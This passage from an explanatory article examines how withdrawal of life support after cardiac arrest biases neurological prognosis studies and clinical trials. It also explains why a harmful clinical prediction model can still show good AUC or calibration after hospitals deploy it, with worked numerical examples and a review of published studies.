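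If none of the 39 patients whom Goetze and colleagues excluded could have recovered, the share of good outcomes among all 140 patients would have been 24% rather than 33%. Their test results suggest that most would have done badly:

| Within 14 days | Treatment ended early | Continued, poor outcome | Continued, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blood level of a protein released by damaged nerve cells (µg/L) | 81.6 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
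| No brain response to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the arm | 48% | 7% | 0% |
| Median best responsiveness score | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The first two rows are more persuasive, because the responsiveness scores are partly a result of withdrawal. Half of the patients whose treatment ended early died within 11 days, so they had less time to improve.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the patients whose treatment had continued and applied it to 30 of the 39. The predicted chance of a poor outcome was at least 90% for 27 of them. But the model also used the responsiveness score, and was fitted to only 74 patients, whose injuries were generally less severe. For one of the 30, a 36-year-old, the predicted chance of a poor outcome was only 20%. That patient and two others with lower predicted risks had serious diseases besides the brain injury, which may be why their treatment ended.

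Self-fulfilling forecasts may still have had some effect on the study's results. Doctors and families knew the test results, and the researchers did not systematically record decisions to limit treatment after the first four weeks. Such decisions could have contributed to some of the 43 deaths.

*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) describes similar evidence from Berlin, where some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results and left intensive care unconscious. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries among them. But a single test could still mislead. One 67-year-old woman recovered even though her brain waves were almost flat at least five days after her cardiac arrest and four and a half days after continuous sedation had stopped.

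Forecasts can look more or less accurate when researchers exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn. Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, studied people in Paris with various brain injuries, most of them several weeks after the injury. Doctors withdrew treatment from 61% of patients with a poor forecast and 4.5% of those with a good one. Among patients who had at least six kinds of test, forecasts were accurate for 84%, but for 74% once the researchers excluded those whose treatment was, or might have been, withdrawn. The same exclusion lowered accuracy from 66% to 50% among patients with fewer tests. Withdrawal may have made the forecasts look better than they were, or the remaining patients may have been harder to assess.

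### Where withdrawal is rare

South Korean law has tightly restricted withdrawal of care since 2018. At least two doctors must declare that a patient cannot recover, and doctors do not encourage families to end treatment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, followed 130 comatose patients at one Korean hospital, of whom 62 had a good outcome at six months. Six of those 62 had lacked pupil and corneal reflexes three to four days after cardiac arrest, and a brain MRI wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in one of 58. No combination of tests wrongly predicted a poor outcome, but the researchers had fitted the combined models to this hospital's patients, which makes a perfect result easier to achieve.

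The European guidelines on forecasting after cardiac arrest require bad signs on at least two of six tests before doctors conclude that a poor outcome is likely. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested this rule on patients in a Korean registry. Another group studied Italian hospitals that did not withdraw treatment. According to Goetze and colleagues, neither study found a false alarm with any recommended pair of tests.

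*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same Korean and Italian cohorts to estimate what would have happened to patients elsewhere if their treatment had continued. The researchers started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The withdrawals came more than 72 hours after the cardiac arrest, at a median of about six days. The researchers then looked for Korean and Italian patients who resembled these patients but whose treatment had continued.

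To find these matches, the researchers estimated each patient's probability of having treatment withdrawn, called a propensity score, from facts such as age, the length of the cardiac arrest and the heart's first recorded rhythm. They paired patients who had similar scores and the same number of bad signs, then compared their outcomes at six months. Some patients had no suitable match.

| Matched patients | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome with continued treatment |
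|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs, Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more bad signs, Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of bad signs, Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Any number of bad signs, Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Among patients with two or more bad signs, the main alternative to death was survival with severe disability, which happened to 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones. For this group, a pessimistic forecast was usually what Mertens and colleagues call operative, in that it led to the patient's death but did not prevent a good recovery.

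Patients with fewer than two bad signs did much better. Lagebrant and colleagues describe the 18% and 26% as rates for patients whose prognosis was uncertain, but the 298 patients in Korea and 166 in Italy include those with two or more bad signs, none of whom did well. Without them, the rates of good outcomes are 37% (55 of 148) in Korea and 46% (43 of 94) in Italy.

These rates may be too high to apply to the patients who died. The matching did not account for whether the Korean patient was still in a coma when the trial patient's treatment ended, so a Korean patient who woke on the fourth day could be matched with a trial patient who was still unconscious on the sixth. A difference in testing may instead have lowered the rates. The matched Korean patients typically had results from two of the guideline's tests, compared with four for the trial patients. More tests would probably have shown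 more bad signs in some of the Korean patients, so they may have been sicker than the trial patients they were matched with.

The researchers also adjusted the results to represent all the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, including those without a match, and estimated that 17–18% of them, or 85 to 88 people, would have had a good outcome with continued treatment. But when they matched patients from the trials and the comparison cohorts regardless of whether treatment was withdrawn, about 31–32% of each group did well. If withdrawal had prevented many recoveries, the trial patients should have done worse than the comparison patients. However, 88 lost recoveries would lower the rate among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients by only about three percentage points, and differences in care between countries could easily hide a difference that small.

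### Withdrawal in the first three days

Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a forecast, partly because sedatives can make a patient look worse. *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (May, Ruthazer and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of not waiting. Among 2,688 patients at 24 hospitals, 459 had treatment withdrawn within three calendar days, and all of them died. In a matched group whose treatment continued, 21% had a good outcome. The researchers predicted that 19% of the 459 would also have had a good outcome if their treatment had continued.

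Data from a North American trial of resuscitation methods gave a similar result. Of 4,265 patients who survived for at least an hour in the hospital, 919 died after doctors withdrew treatment within about three days because they predicted a poor neurological outcome. Among matched patients whose treatment continued through that period, 16% left the hospital with good function. If the pattern held across the United States, early withdrawal would prevent about 1,500 such recoveries each year.

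However, the trial had no detailed records of patients' neurological condition. Some of the matched patients may have been waking up when doctors withdrew treatment from the others, which would make the 16% estimate too high. But doctors also later withdrew treatment from some of the matched patients, which would make it too low.

Researchers estimate that 16–19% of patients would have recovered well if treatment had continued, whether it was withdrawn in the first three days or later. All three estimates come from matching and may share its weaknesses, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. The Pittsburgh experts were much more pessimistic. Their median estimate was below 1%, even though their definition of recovery included patients who woke but depended on others for daily care.

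Part of this gap arises because the experts also assessed patients who died of organ failure. They could see scans and brain-wave recordings that weren't used for matching in the North American trial, and these may have revealed injuries too severe for recovery. They also knew that every patient in the main review had died. The matched estimates are probably too high and the experts' estimates are probably too low, but the true figure between them can't be determined from the available data.

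### Sound tests and uneven practice

The case for combining tests is strong. In the Korean and Italian cohorts that Lagebrant and colleagues used, 413 patients had two or more bad signs, and none of them had a good outcome. The only known exception in these studies is the German patient whose bad signs disappeared in the second week. The true error rate could still be above zero. Even where withdrawal is rare, doctors may treat a patient less intensively once they expect a poor outcome, so some self-fulfilling effect could remain. But errors as common as those from single reflex tests would very probably have shown up among so many patients.

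That evidence supports withdrawal only when doctors have waited and found at least two bad signs. In the two trials, about 38% of the patients with enough test results did not have two bad signs when their treatment ended. This does not mean that the doctors broke the rules of the time, because Lagebrant and colleagues applied the 2021 guidelines retrospectively. The trials required full intensive care for most patients until a formal assessment at least four days after the cardiac arrest, and ordinary hospitals may be less strict.

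In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, and half came within 76 hours. But a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients die before doctors can make a reliable forecast, and without the tests that guidelines recommend. In the North American trial, if two hospitals were picked at random, the odds of early withdrawal were typically about 60% higher at one than at the other, even after adjustment for differences between hospitals.

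Waiting longer to withdraw treatment is not enough if the evidence remains unclear. Lagebrant and colleagues divided the withdrawals in the trials at the median time, about six days. Two or more bad signs were present in 71% of the patients in the earlier group and 54% of those in the later group. Among the Korean and Italian patients matched to the earlier group, 10–15% did well, compared with 23–30% of those matched to the later group. Doctors probably withdrew treatment first from the patients with the clearest signs of severe damage. The remaining patients were harder to judge, and doctors eventually ended treatment for some of them without a second bad sign. The guidelines recommend continued observation and repeated assessment for such patients.

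Factors other than test results also influence the decision. The research collected in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, mostly on strokes and head injuries, consistently finds that doctors withdraw treatment more often from older patients. In one study, younger adults met more of the criteria for a poor prognosis than patients over 65, but their treatment continued for longer. Most studies that examined race, nearly all of them American, found that withdrawal was more common among white patients.

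Some of these differences may reflect what patients wanted or what their families believed they would have wanted, for instance if a patient had other serious diseases or would not have accepted a severe disability. The studies of lost recoveries can't separate these choices from mistaken forecasts. Even if 18% of the patients would have recovered, that would not mean that 18% of the decisions were wrong.

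Other departures from the guidelines may have practical causes. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found large differences in which tests patients received and how much each test contributed to the final forecast. Some tests are also slow or hard to get. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* compared 39 withdrawals of care from before a blood test for brain damage could be processed locally with 30 from afterwards. More of the later forecasts followed the guidelines, but with so few patients and no comparison hospital, other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement.

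## How withdrawal of care biases clinical trials

Withdrawing treatment from patients who could have recovered also distorts research on new therapies. Suppose a drug protects the brain after cardiac arrest, but doctors end life support before some of the patients it helped have time to wake. The trial counts these patients as deaths, and the drug looks weaker than it is. If hospitals then don't adopt it, doctors have one more reason to consider such patients beyond help.

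Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the groups alike only at the start of a trial, apart from chance differences. Doctors decide whether to withdraw life support days later, when the treatment may already have changed which patients are alive and what their test results look like. Withdrawal can then be a mediator, a step on the causal path from treatment to outcome. For example, a drug that wakes patients sooner may save some of them because their doctors then continue life support. When a trial tests a forecasting tool, the tool is supposed to affect outcomes by changing these decisions.

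Such a trial still measures how patients fare when hospitals with a certain policy on life support start using the drug. But the drug's effect could differ if patients were kept on life support, so the result may not apply in a country where doctors rarely withdraw it.

### Two heart drugs and a placebo

Kudenchuk, Brown and Daya (2016), in *Amiodarone, Lidocaine, or Placebo in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared two heart-rhythm drugs with a saline placebo. Their main analysis covered 3,026 patients whose dangerous heart rhythm had persisted or returned after at least one electric shock. Paramedics gave the treatments before patients reached the hospital, and with rare exceptions nobody caring for the patients knew which treatment they had received. Survival was about three percentage points higher with amiodarone than with placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant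 (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.0).

Callaway and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed this trial in *Estimating bias from withdrawal of life sustaining treatment in clinical trials* to see whether withdrawal could have affected the result. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026) summarize the findings in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*. Among patients admitted to the hospital, nearly 94% of those whose treatment was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the others. Much of that gap may exist because doctors withdrew treatment from the sickest patients. Withdrawal was also significantly more common in both drug groups than in the placebo group, which is stronger evidence that it could have affected the result.

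Kudenchuk and colleagues had written that the frequency of withdrawal did not differ significantly between the groups. Both statements can be true if their denominators differ. Callaway and colleagues' percentages fit the trial's survival figures only if they are shares of all patients, including those who died before admission. The fourth row below gives them as shares of admitted patients.

| | Amiodarone | Lidocaine | Placebo |
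|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the hospital | 45.7% | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Treatment withdrawn, share of all patients | 14% | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| Survived to discharge | 24.4% | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| Treatment withdrawn, share of admitted patients | about 31% | about 31% | about 27% |

About half of the extra withdrawals occurred because more patients in the drug groups reached the hospital alive. The remaining gap among admitted patients could be due to chance, or the drugs may have restarted the hearts of some patients whose brains had already gone too long without oxygen. Either way, keeping doctors unaware of the treatment did not ensure equal rates of withdrawal across the groups, because the drugs affected which patients the doctors saw.

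### Filling in the missing outcomes

Callaway and colleagues recalculated the drugs' effects under several assumptions about the patients who died after withdrawal. The simplest approach is to set bounds by assuming that all these patients would have died anyway, or that all would have lived. In a rough calculation from the published percentages, if all would have died anyway, the difference in survival between amiodarone and placebo is 3.4 percentage points, before adjustment for the trial's interim analyses. If all would have lived, survival rises to about 38% with amiodarone and 31% with placebo, a difference of 6.4 points, which is about the size of the effect the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

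Neither extreme is likely. Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that close to 18% would have had a good outcome. If 18% would have lived, the difference is about 4 points. That is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, but the original result was close enough to significance that a small change could matter.

Santos-Miranda and colleagues report that the alternative assumptions consistently produced larger estimated benefits, particularly for amiodarone. This is partly a result of the method. Care was withdrawn from more patients in the drug groups, so assuming that the same share of these patients would have lived in every group adds more survivors to the drug groups. If the extra patients had worse brain injuries, the assumption overstates the drugs' benefit. Without assuming that the share was the same in every group, amiodarone could have been anywhere from 7 points worse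 than placebo to 17 points better.

Other methods use data from similar patients whose treatment continued. Imputation uses these patients to predict each missing outcome. Inverse probability weighting counts them more heavily. If doctors withdrew treatment from three of every four patients of a certain age and severity, the fourth patient counts four times, to represent all four. An augmented version combines the weights with a prediction of the outcome, and it works if either the model of withdrawal or the model of the outcome is correct. All of these methods assume that the records contain every important factor that affected both withdrawal and recovery. They also need some similar patients whose treatment continued, and there are none if doctors always withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient.

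Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025), in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used simulated patients with traumatic brain injury to show how much these assumptions matter. They created 10,000 datasets of 500 patients each, in which 27.5% of patients would have had a good outcome if doctors had not withdrawn anyone's treatment. They then varied how doctors chose patients for withdrawal and tested three ways of estimating that figure.

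| Basis for withdrawal | Patients left out | Counted as poor outcomes | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would have done badly | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Six recorded factors, such as age and injury severity | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| One unrecorded factor | 30.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| Recorded and unrecorded factors | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

Counting every withdrawal as a poor outcome, as trials usually do, gave the right answer only when doctors never made a wrong forecast. Weighting worked when the records explained the doctors' choices, but it overestimated recovery when the doctors knew something missing from the records. A researcher with real data can't tell which row applies, because that depends on the outcomes that withdrawal made unobservable. Healy and colleagues consider the last row the most realistic, and weighting came closest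 to the right answer in that row. The sizes of the errors depend on numbers the researchers chose for the simulation, which estimated how often patients recover rather than how well a treatment works.

### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Researchers often adjust for factors such as age by comparing patients of similar ages and then combining the results. Adjusting for withdrawal of care in the same way can make a helpful drug look harmful.

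Suppose each group in a trial has 100 comatose patients, 50 with mild brain injuries and 50 with severe ones. In the placebo group, doctors withdraw treatment from all 50 patients with severe injuries, who die, and 40 of the 50 with mild injuries survive. In the drug group, 40 of the patients with mild injuries also survive, but the drug improves the condition of 20 severely injured patients enough for doctors to continue treating them, and 8 of these survive. The drug has therefore saved eight lives, with 48 survivors compared with 40 on placebo.

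Among patients whose treatment continued, 40 of 50 survived on placebo (80%), but only 48 of 70 survived on the drug (69%). Among those whose treatment ended, nobody survived in either group. The drug would therefore appear to lower survival in an analysis that adjusts for withdrawal. The drug group looks worse because it includes 20 badly injured patients whose counterparts in the placebo group are missing from the comparison.

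The same problem arises in other trials when researchers compare only the patients who reached a certain point. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* (2018) uses the example of knee surgery. If surgery affects who survives, and some patient characteristics affect both survival and knee pain, comparing pain among survivors may not show the surgery's effect on pain.

### How mistaken withdrawals change the measured effect

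In *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes* (2026), Taran, Singh and colleagues simulated trials in patients with acute brain injuries, including from stroke and cardiac arrest. They assumed that doctors withdrew treatment from some patients who would otherwise have had a good outcome, and that all these patients died. They call the share of potential good outcomes lost this way the misclassified fraction.

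If this fraction is the same in both groups, it shrinks a real effect. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients would do well with standard care and 600 of 1,000 with a new treatment. If doctors mistakenly withdraw care from 10% of these patients in each group, 450 and 540 do well, and the benefit falls from 100 patients to 90. The treatment group loses more patients because it had more good outcomes to lose. In general, if *m* is the misclassified fraction,

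observed effect = (1 − *m*) × true effect.

A harmful treatment also looks less harmful, while a useless one still appears to have no effect.

The direction of the error is less predictable when doctors know who received the new treatment, as they usually do in trials of surgery. Doctors who believe in the treatment may wait longer before giving up on patients who received it. Taran and colleagues modelled this by making the misclassified fraction 20% lower in the treatment group. That group then loses a smaller share of its good outcomes, but may still lose more in total if the treatment works well. The table shows the same calculation for four treatments, with a misclassified fraction of 10% for standard care and effects in percentage points.

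| Good outcomes with standard care and with treatment | True effect | Measured effect, 10% lost in both groups | Measured effect, 8% lost in treatment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | +10 | +9.0 | +10.2 |
| 14% and 24% | +10 | +9.0 | +9.5 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 50% and 45% | −5 | −4.5 | −3.6 |

With these fractions, the trial makes a useless treatment seem to help, and it exaggerates the benefit of any treatment that raises the chance of a good outcome by less than a quarter in relative terms, such as from 50% to 60%. It understates the benefit if the relative increase is larger, such as from 14% to 24%. If doctors distrust the new treatment and give up sooner on patients who received it, the bias runs in the opposite direction.

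Taran and colleagues simulated 199,000 trials with misclassified fractions from 2% to 20%. Across their scenarios, the statistical conclusion changed in a median of 22.1% of trials, for example from a significant benefit to no significant effect. Mistaken withdrawals probably caused only some of these changes. The researchers made each trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). About a fifth of trials of an effective treatment would therefore miss the effect even if doctors never withdrew care by mistake, and the count appears to include these chance failures. In the unblinded simulations, for instance, a useless treatment appeared effective in a median of 4.7% of trials, close to the 5% rate of false alarms that the usual significance test allows.

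For the treatment that raises good outcomes from 50% to 60%, equal misclassification in both groups reduces power from 80% to about 78% if the misclassified fraction is 2%, 71% if it is 10%, and 61% if it is 20%. Mistaken withdrawals would therefore cause 2 to 19 more of every 100 such trials to miss the benefit.

Nobody knows what fraction of potential good outcomes is lost to withdrawal of care, and it is easy to confuse with the share of withdrawals that were mistaken. The 18% that Lagebrant and colleagues estimated is a share of withdrawals, and the same lost recoveries make up about 9% of all potential good outcomes. The experts' estimates in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* imply a minimum of 1–6%. Taran and colleagues' highest value, 20%, may be too high for cardiac arrest trials that require doctors to wait before withdrawing treatment.

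### What trials report

Readers can't judge this bias in most published trials because the reports omit how often doctors withdrew treatment. Taran and colleagues reviewed 69 brain-injury trials published in ten leading journals from 2015 to 2024 and found this figure in only 17 (25%). In those trials, doctors withdrew treatment from a median of 22% of enrolled patients, and these decisions preceded a median of 66% of deaths.

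Cardiac arrest researchers did best, reporting how often doctors withdrew treatment in 11 of 19 trials, compared with 2 of 27 for strokes caused by a blocked artery. Withdrawal may be rare in some stroke trials, in which case the omission matters less. Only cardiac arrest researchers reported when doctors withdrew treatment (9 trials), why (10) or whether they followed standard criteria to forecast the patient's outcome (7).

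Trials on traumatic brain injury have hardly improved at reporting how often doctors withdrew treatment. An earlier review found that 20% of 41 trials published between 2002 and 2015 reported this, and the newer review found that 2 of 9 did. Reporting is also poor in intensive care trials more generally. *Methodological management of end-of-life decision data in intensive care studies* (2019) found that only 62 of 178 trials (35%) described how the researchers had handled end-of-life decisions.

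Better reporting would let other researchers calculate bounds and weights, but it would not reveal what would have happened to the patients who died. Taran and colleagues tried a weighting method on some of their simulated trials, and it reduced the bias. However, they did not model the characteristics of individual patients, which make weighting difficult in practice.

Researchers can do more before a trial begins. Several cardiac arrest trials have set a minimum waiting period and standard criteria for withdrawal, which should reduce mistakes. Taran and colleagues also suggest enrolling extra patients to make up for lost statistical power. By the formula above, a blinded trial would need about 23% more patients to offset a misclassified fraction of 10%, and about 56% more for a fraction of 20%. The larger trial would be more likely to detect a benefit but would still underestimate its size.

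## Why a harmful model can look accurate after deployment

A prediction model that harms patients can still look accurate after a hospital starts using it. In a 2023 preprint, published in *Patterns* in 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can lead doctors to stop giving patients a useful treatment and become better at ranking patients as a result. A model that saves lives can also become worse at ranking patients, so monitoring accuracy after deployment, as hospitals are often urged to do, may not reveal harm.

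### Thresholds and definitions

The proof covers a binary treatment, a binary outcome, and a single binary fact about each patient, such as whether a tumor grows fast. Before the hospital has the model, its doctors ignore this fact and treat either everyone or no one. Researchers train the model on records from that period, so it predicts outcomes under the old treatment policy. The hospital then chooses a threshold and treats only the patients whose predicted probability is above it.

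This rule directs treatment to the patients at highest risk if the model predicts a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and to the patients most likely to do well if it predicts a good one, such as survival. Doctors use both kinds of rule. They give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, and they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor prognosis, on the grounds that it would be futile.

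Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if at least one group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment. This definition differs from the ordinary meaning because it depends only on how well the model ranks patients, so even a model that changes nothing counts as self-fulfilling.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

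The main example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts want fewer patients to receive it. A hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem justifiable, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of surviving six months. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all.

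Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones, and treats them all. Six-month survival is 60% for slow tumors and 40% for fast ones, and the model predicts exactly these figures. The hospital sets its treatment threshold at 50%, so it stops treating patients with fast tumors, and their survival falls to 20%.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumors treated |
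|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| Share of survivors who had slow tumors | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of deaths among patients with fast tumors | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it gave the higher chance of survival and the share of the dead it gave the lower chance. The AUC was (0.60 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.60 before the change and (0.75 + 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.71 afterwards. The model's ranking looks better because the 20 additional deaths were all among patients it had already ranked low. The Brier score also improves, falling from 0.240 to 0.220.

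The hospital could have halved its use of radiotherapy without causing any deaths by stopping it for slow-growing tumors instead. The model could not have shown this because it predicts who will survive under the old policy, not who benefits from treatment.

### What a change in AUC means

In this setting, the AUC rises whenever the gap between the two groups widens. A threshold rule treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. If treatment makes that outcome more likely in both groups, the rule widens the gap and raises the AUC whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. If they treated everyone, the rule harms patients in the lower group by withdrawing their treatment, which makes the outcome less likely for them. If they treated no one, the rule helps patients in the higher group by giving them the treatment.

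To tell harm from benefit, one therefore needs to know what the model predicts and what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the combinations:

| Predicted outcome and new rule | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
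| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row, as does a model that leads doctors to withdraw life support from some patients when they had previously continued it for everyone. The pneumonia model that van Geloven and colleagues describe, which predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma, roughly fits the third row. If doctors had sent these patients home, more of them would have died and the AUC would have fallen, so routine checks might have revealed the problem.

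A high AUC on old records does not rule out harm after deployment, even if researchers confirmed the AUC at other hospitals, because the proof does not depend on how accurate the model was initially. The usual approval procedures do not rule out this harm either. *From algorithms to action* makes this criticism of validation guidelines in general and of the checklist that the American Joint Committee on Cancer uses to endorse risk models.

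The same predictions can help or harm depending on who receives the treatment. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science, gives an example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital buys a tool that predicts which patients will recover poorly after knee replacement, intending to offer them intensive rehabilitation. But places are scarce, so the hospital gives them to the patients with the best predicted recovery instead. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the tool's accuracy.

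### Helpful models that appear to fail

The bottom row of the table includes models that look inaccurate because they lead to effective treatment. Suppose 100 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors prescribe the drug, and the group's risk falls to 20%. Heart attacks drop from 50 to 30, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon it.

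In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) reproduced this effect with a published model and real health records. They assumed that clinicians would treat a share of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that treatment would prevent a share of the bad outcomes. As either share grew, more of the model's correct warnings turned into apparent false alarms. The AUC fell significantly as both shares approached 100%, though the model had not changed.

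The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of only 0.63 at one large center and missed two-thirds of patients with the condition, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment may help explain results of this kind. But alerts would have to prevent sepsis in seven of every eight correctly flagged patients to make a model that really detects 80% of cases appear to detect only a third. Treatment may have lowered the score somewhat, but a weak model more likely explains most of the poor performance.

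Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds back the outcomes that treatment prevented. In the heart attack example, 20 of the 100 flagged patients have heart attacks and the drug prevents 20 more, so the corrected rate is 40%, as the model predicted. The correction recovered the true accuracy in their simulations. It assumes that researchers can estimate the treatment's effect without bias from unrecorded differences between patients, and that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

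The same arithmetic would expose the harm in the radiotherapy example. Eighty of the 100 patients with fast tumors die, and stopping treatment caused 20 of those deaths, so the corrected accuracy is 60%. But a hospital that knew radiotherapy saved 20 of every 100 such patients would have had no reason to stop it. Estimates of how many patients would have recovered had they stayed on life support differ widely, so the corrected accuracy for those predictions would be just as uncertain.

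### The calibration theorem

Calibration gives a clearer warning than the AUC. After the hospital stops treating fast tumors, the radiotherapy model still predicts 40% survival for these patients, but only 20% survive. The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. In each group,

observed rate − predicted rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment.

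After deployment, the share of patients with fast-growing tumors who receive radiotherapy falls from 100% to 0%. Radiotherapy raises their survival by 20 percentage points, so their observed survival is 20 points below the prediction. The share of patients with slow-growing tumors who are treated does not change, so the prediction for them remains correct.

The calibration theorem follows from this equation. If a model is well calibrated on the old records and remains so after deployment, the right-hand side must be zero for both groups. So each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different treatment that doesn't change the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

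The theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts, so calling the model "useless" is too strong. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy for slow tumors, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. The hospital would still have achieved its aim, because 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival.

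Calibration also shows whether outcomes have improved or worsened. If a model predicts a rate of 40% and the observed rate is 20%, this indicates harm if the outcome is survival and benefit if it is heart attacks, provided nothing else has changed. Many hospitals would never see the gap, however, because researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

### How the warning disappears

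A hospital that notices the gap may decide that its model is out of date and refit it to recent patients. The updated radiotherapy model predicts 20% survival for fast tumors and is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC is still 0.71, and its Brier score improves again, to 0.200. None of these figures reflects the fact that 40% of patients with fast tumors used to survive.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so the patient dies, as do others like them. After recalibration, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients, and further retraining can't correct the error while the hospital keeps denying them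 ECMO.

Updating a model can be the right response when the patients or their illnesses have changed. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tested a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Their monitoring method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they continually retrained it. However, retraining on the outcomes of all patients would also keep a model calibrated through a harmful change in treatment, which would prevent the alarm.

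Feng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment that its warnings prompt. The AUC is misleading in this group because most high-risk patients were treated and are therefore excluded. Calibration remains a fair test if doctors' choices depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any unrecorded influence on those choices stays the same over time. However, the test detects problems more slowly as doctors trust the model more, because they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated.

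In the radiotherapy example, the equivalent check would cover the patients whose care still follows the old policy. All of them have slow tumors, so the check would include nobody with a fast tumor. It would show no problem, because 60% of the patients it covers survive, as predicted.

Changes in the mix of patients can also hide the harm. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that AUC and calibration should respond differently to such changes when a model predicts a future outcome from its causes, such as heart disease from age. If a clinic starts to see older patients, the AUC will usually change, but the risk at any given age should not, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated. A shift in the AUC alone is therefore no cause for concern, but a marked shift in calibration calls for investigation. He checked this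 against 1,170 later tests of 342 heart disease models. As expected, the AUC varied more for models that forecast outcomes than for models that diagnose existing disease, but only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

Suppose the radiotherapy hospital next sees 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have slow tumors and 100 have fast ones. It still treats only the slow tumors, and survival stays at 60% for patients with slow tumors and 20% for those with fast ones. Overall survival is now 56%, higher than the original 50%. The AUC is 0.57, lower than the original 0.60, which would be a sign of benefit according to the table. Average predicted survival is 58%, only two points above the observed figure. All three numbers are reassuring, although patients with fast tumors are half as likely to survive as they were before the model. The hospital would have to check calibration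 separately for each group to see this harm.

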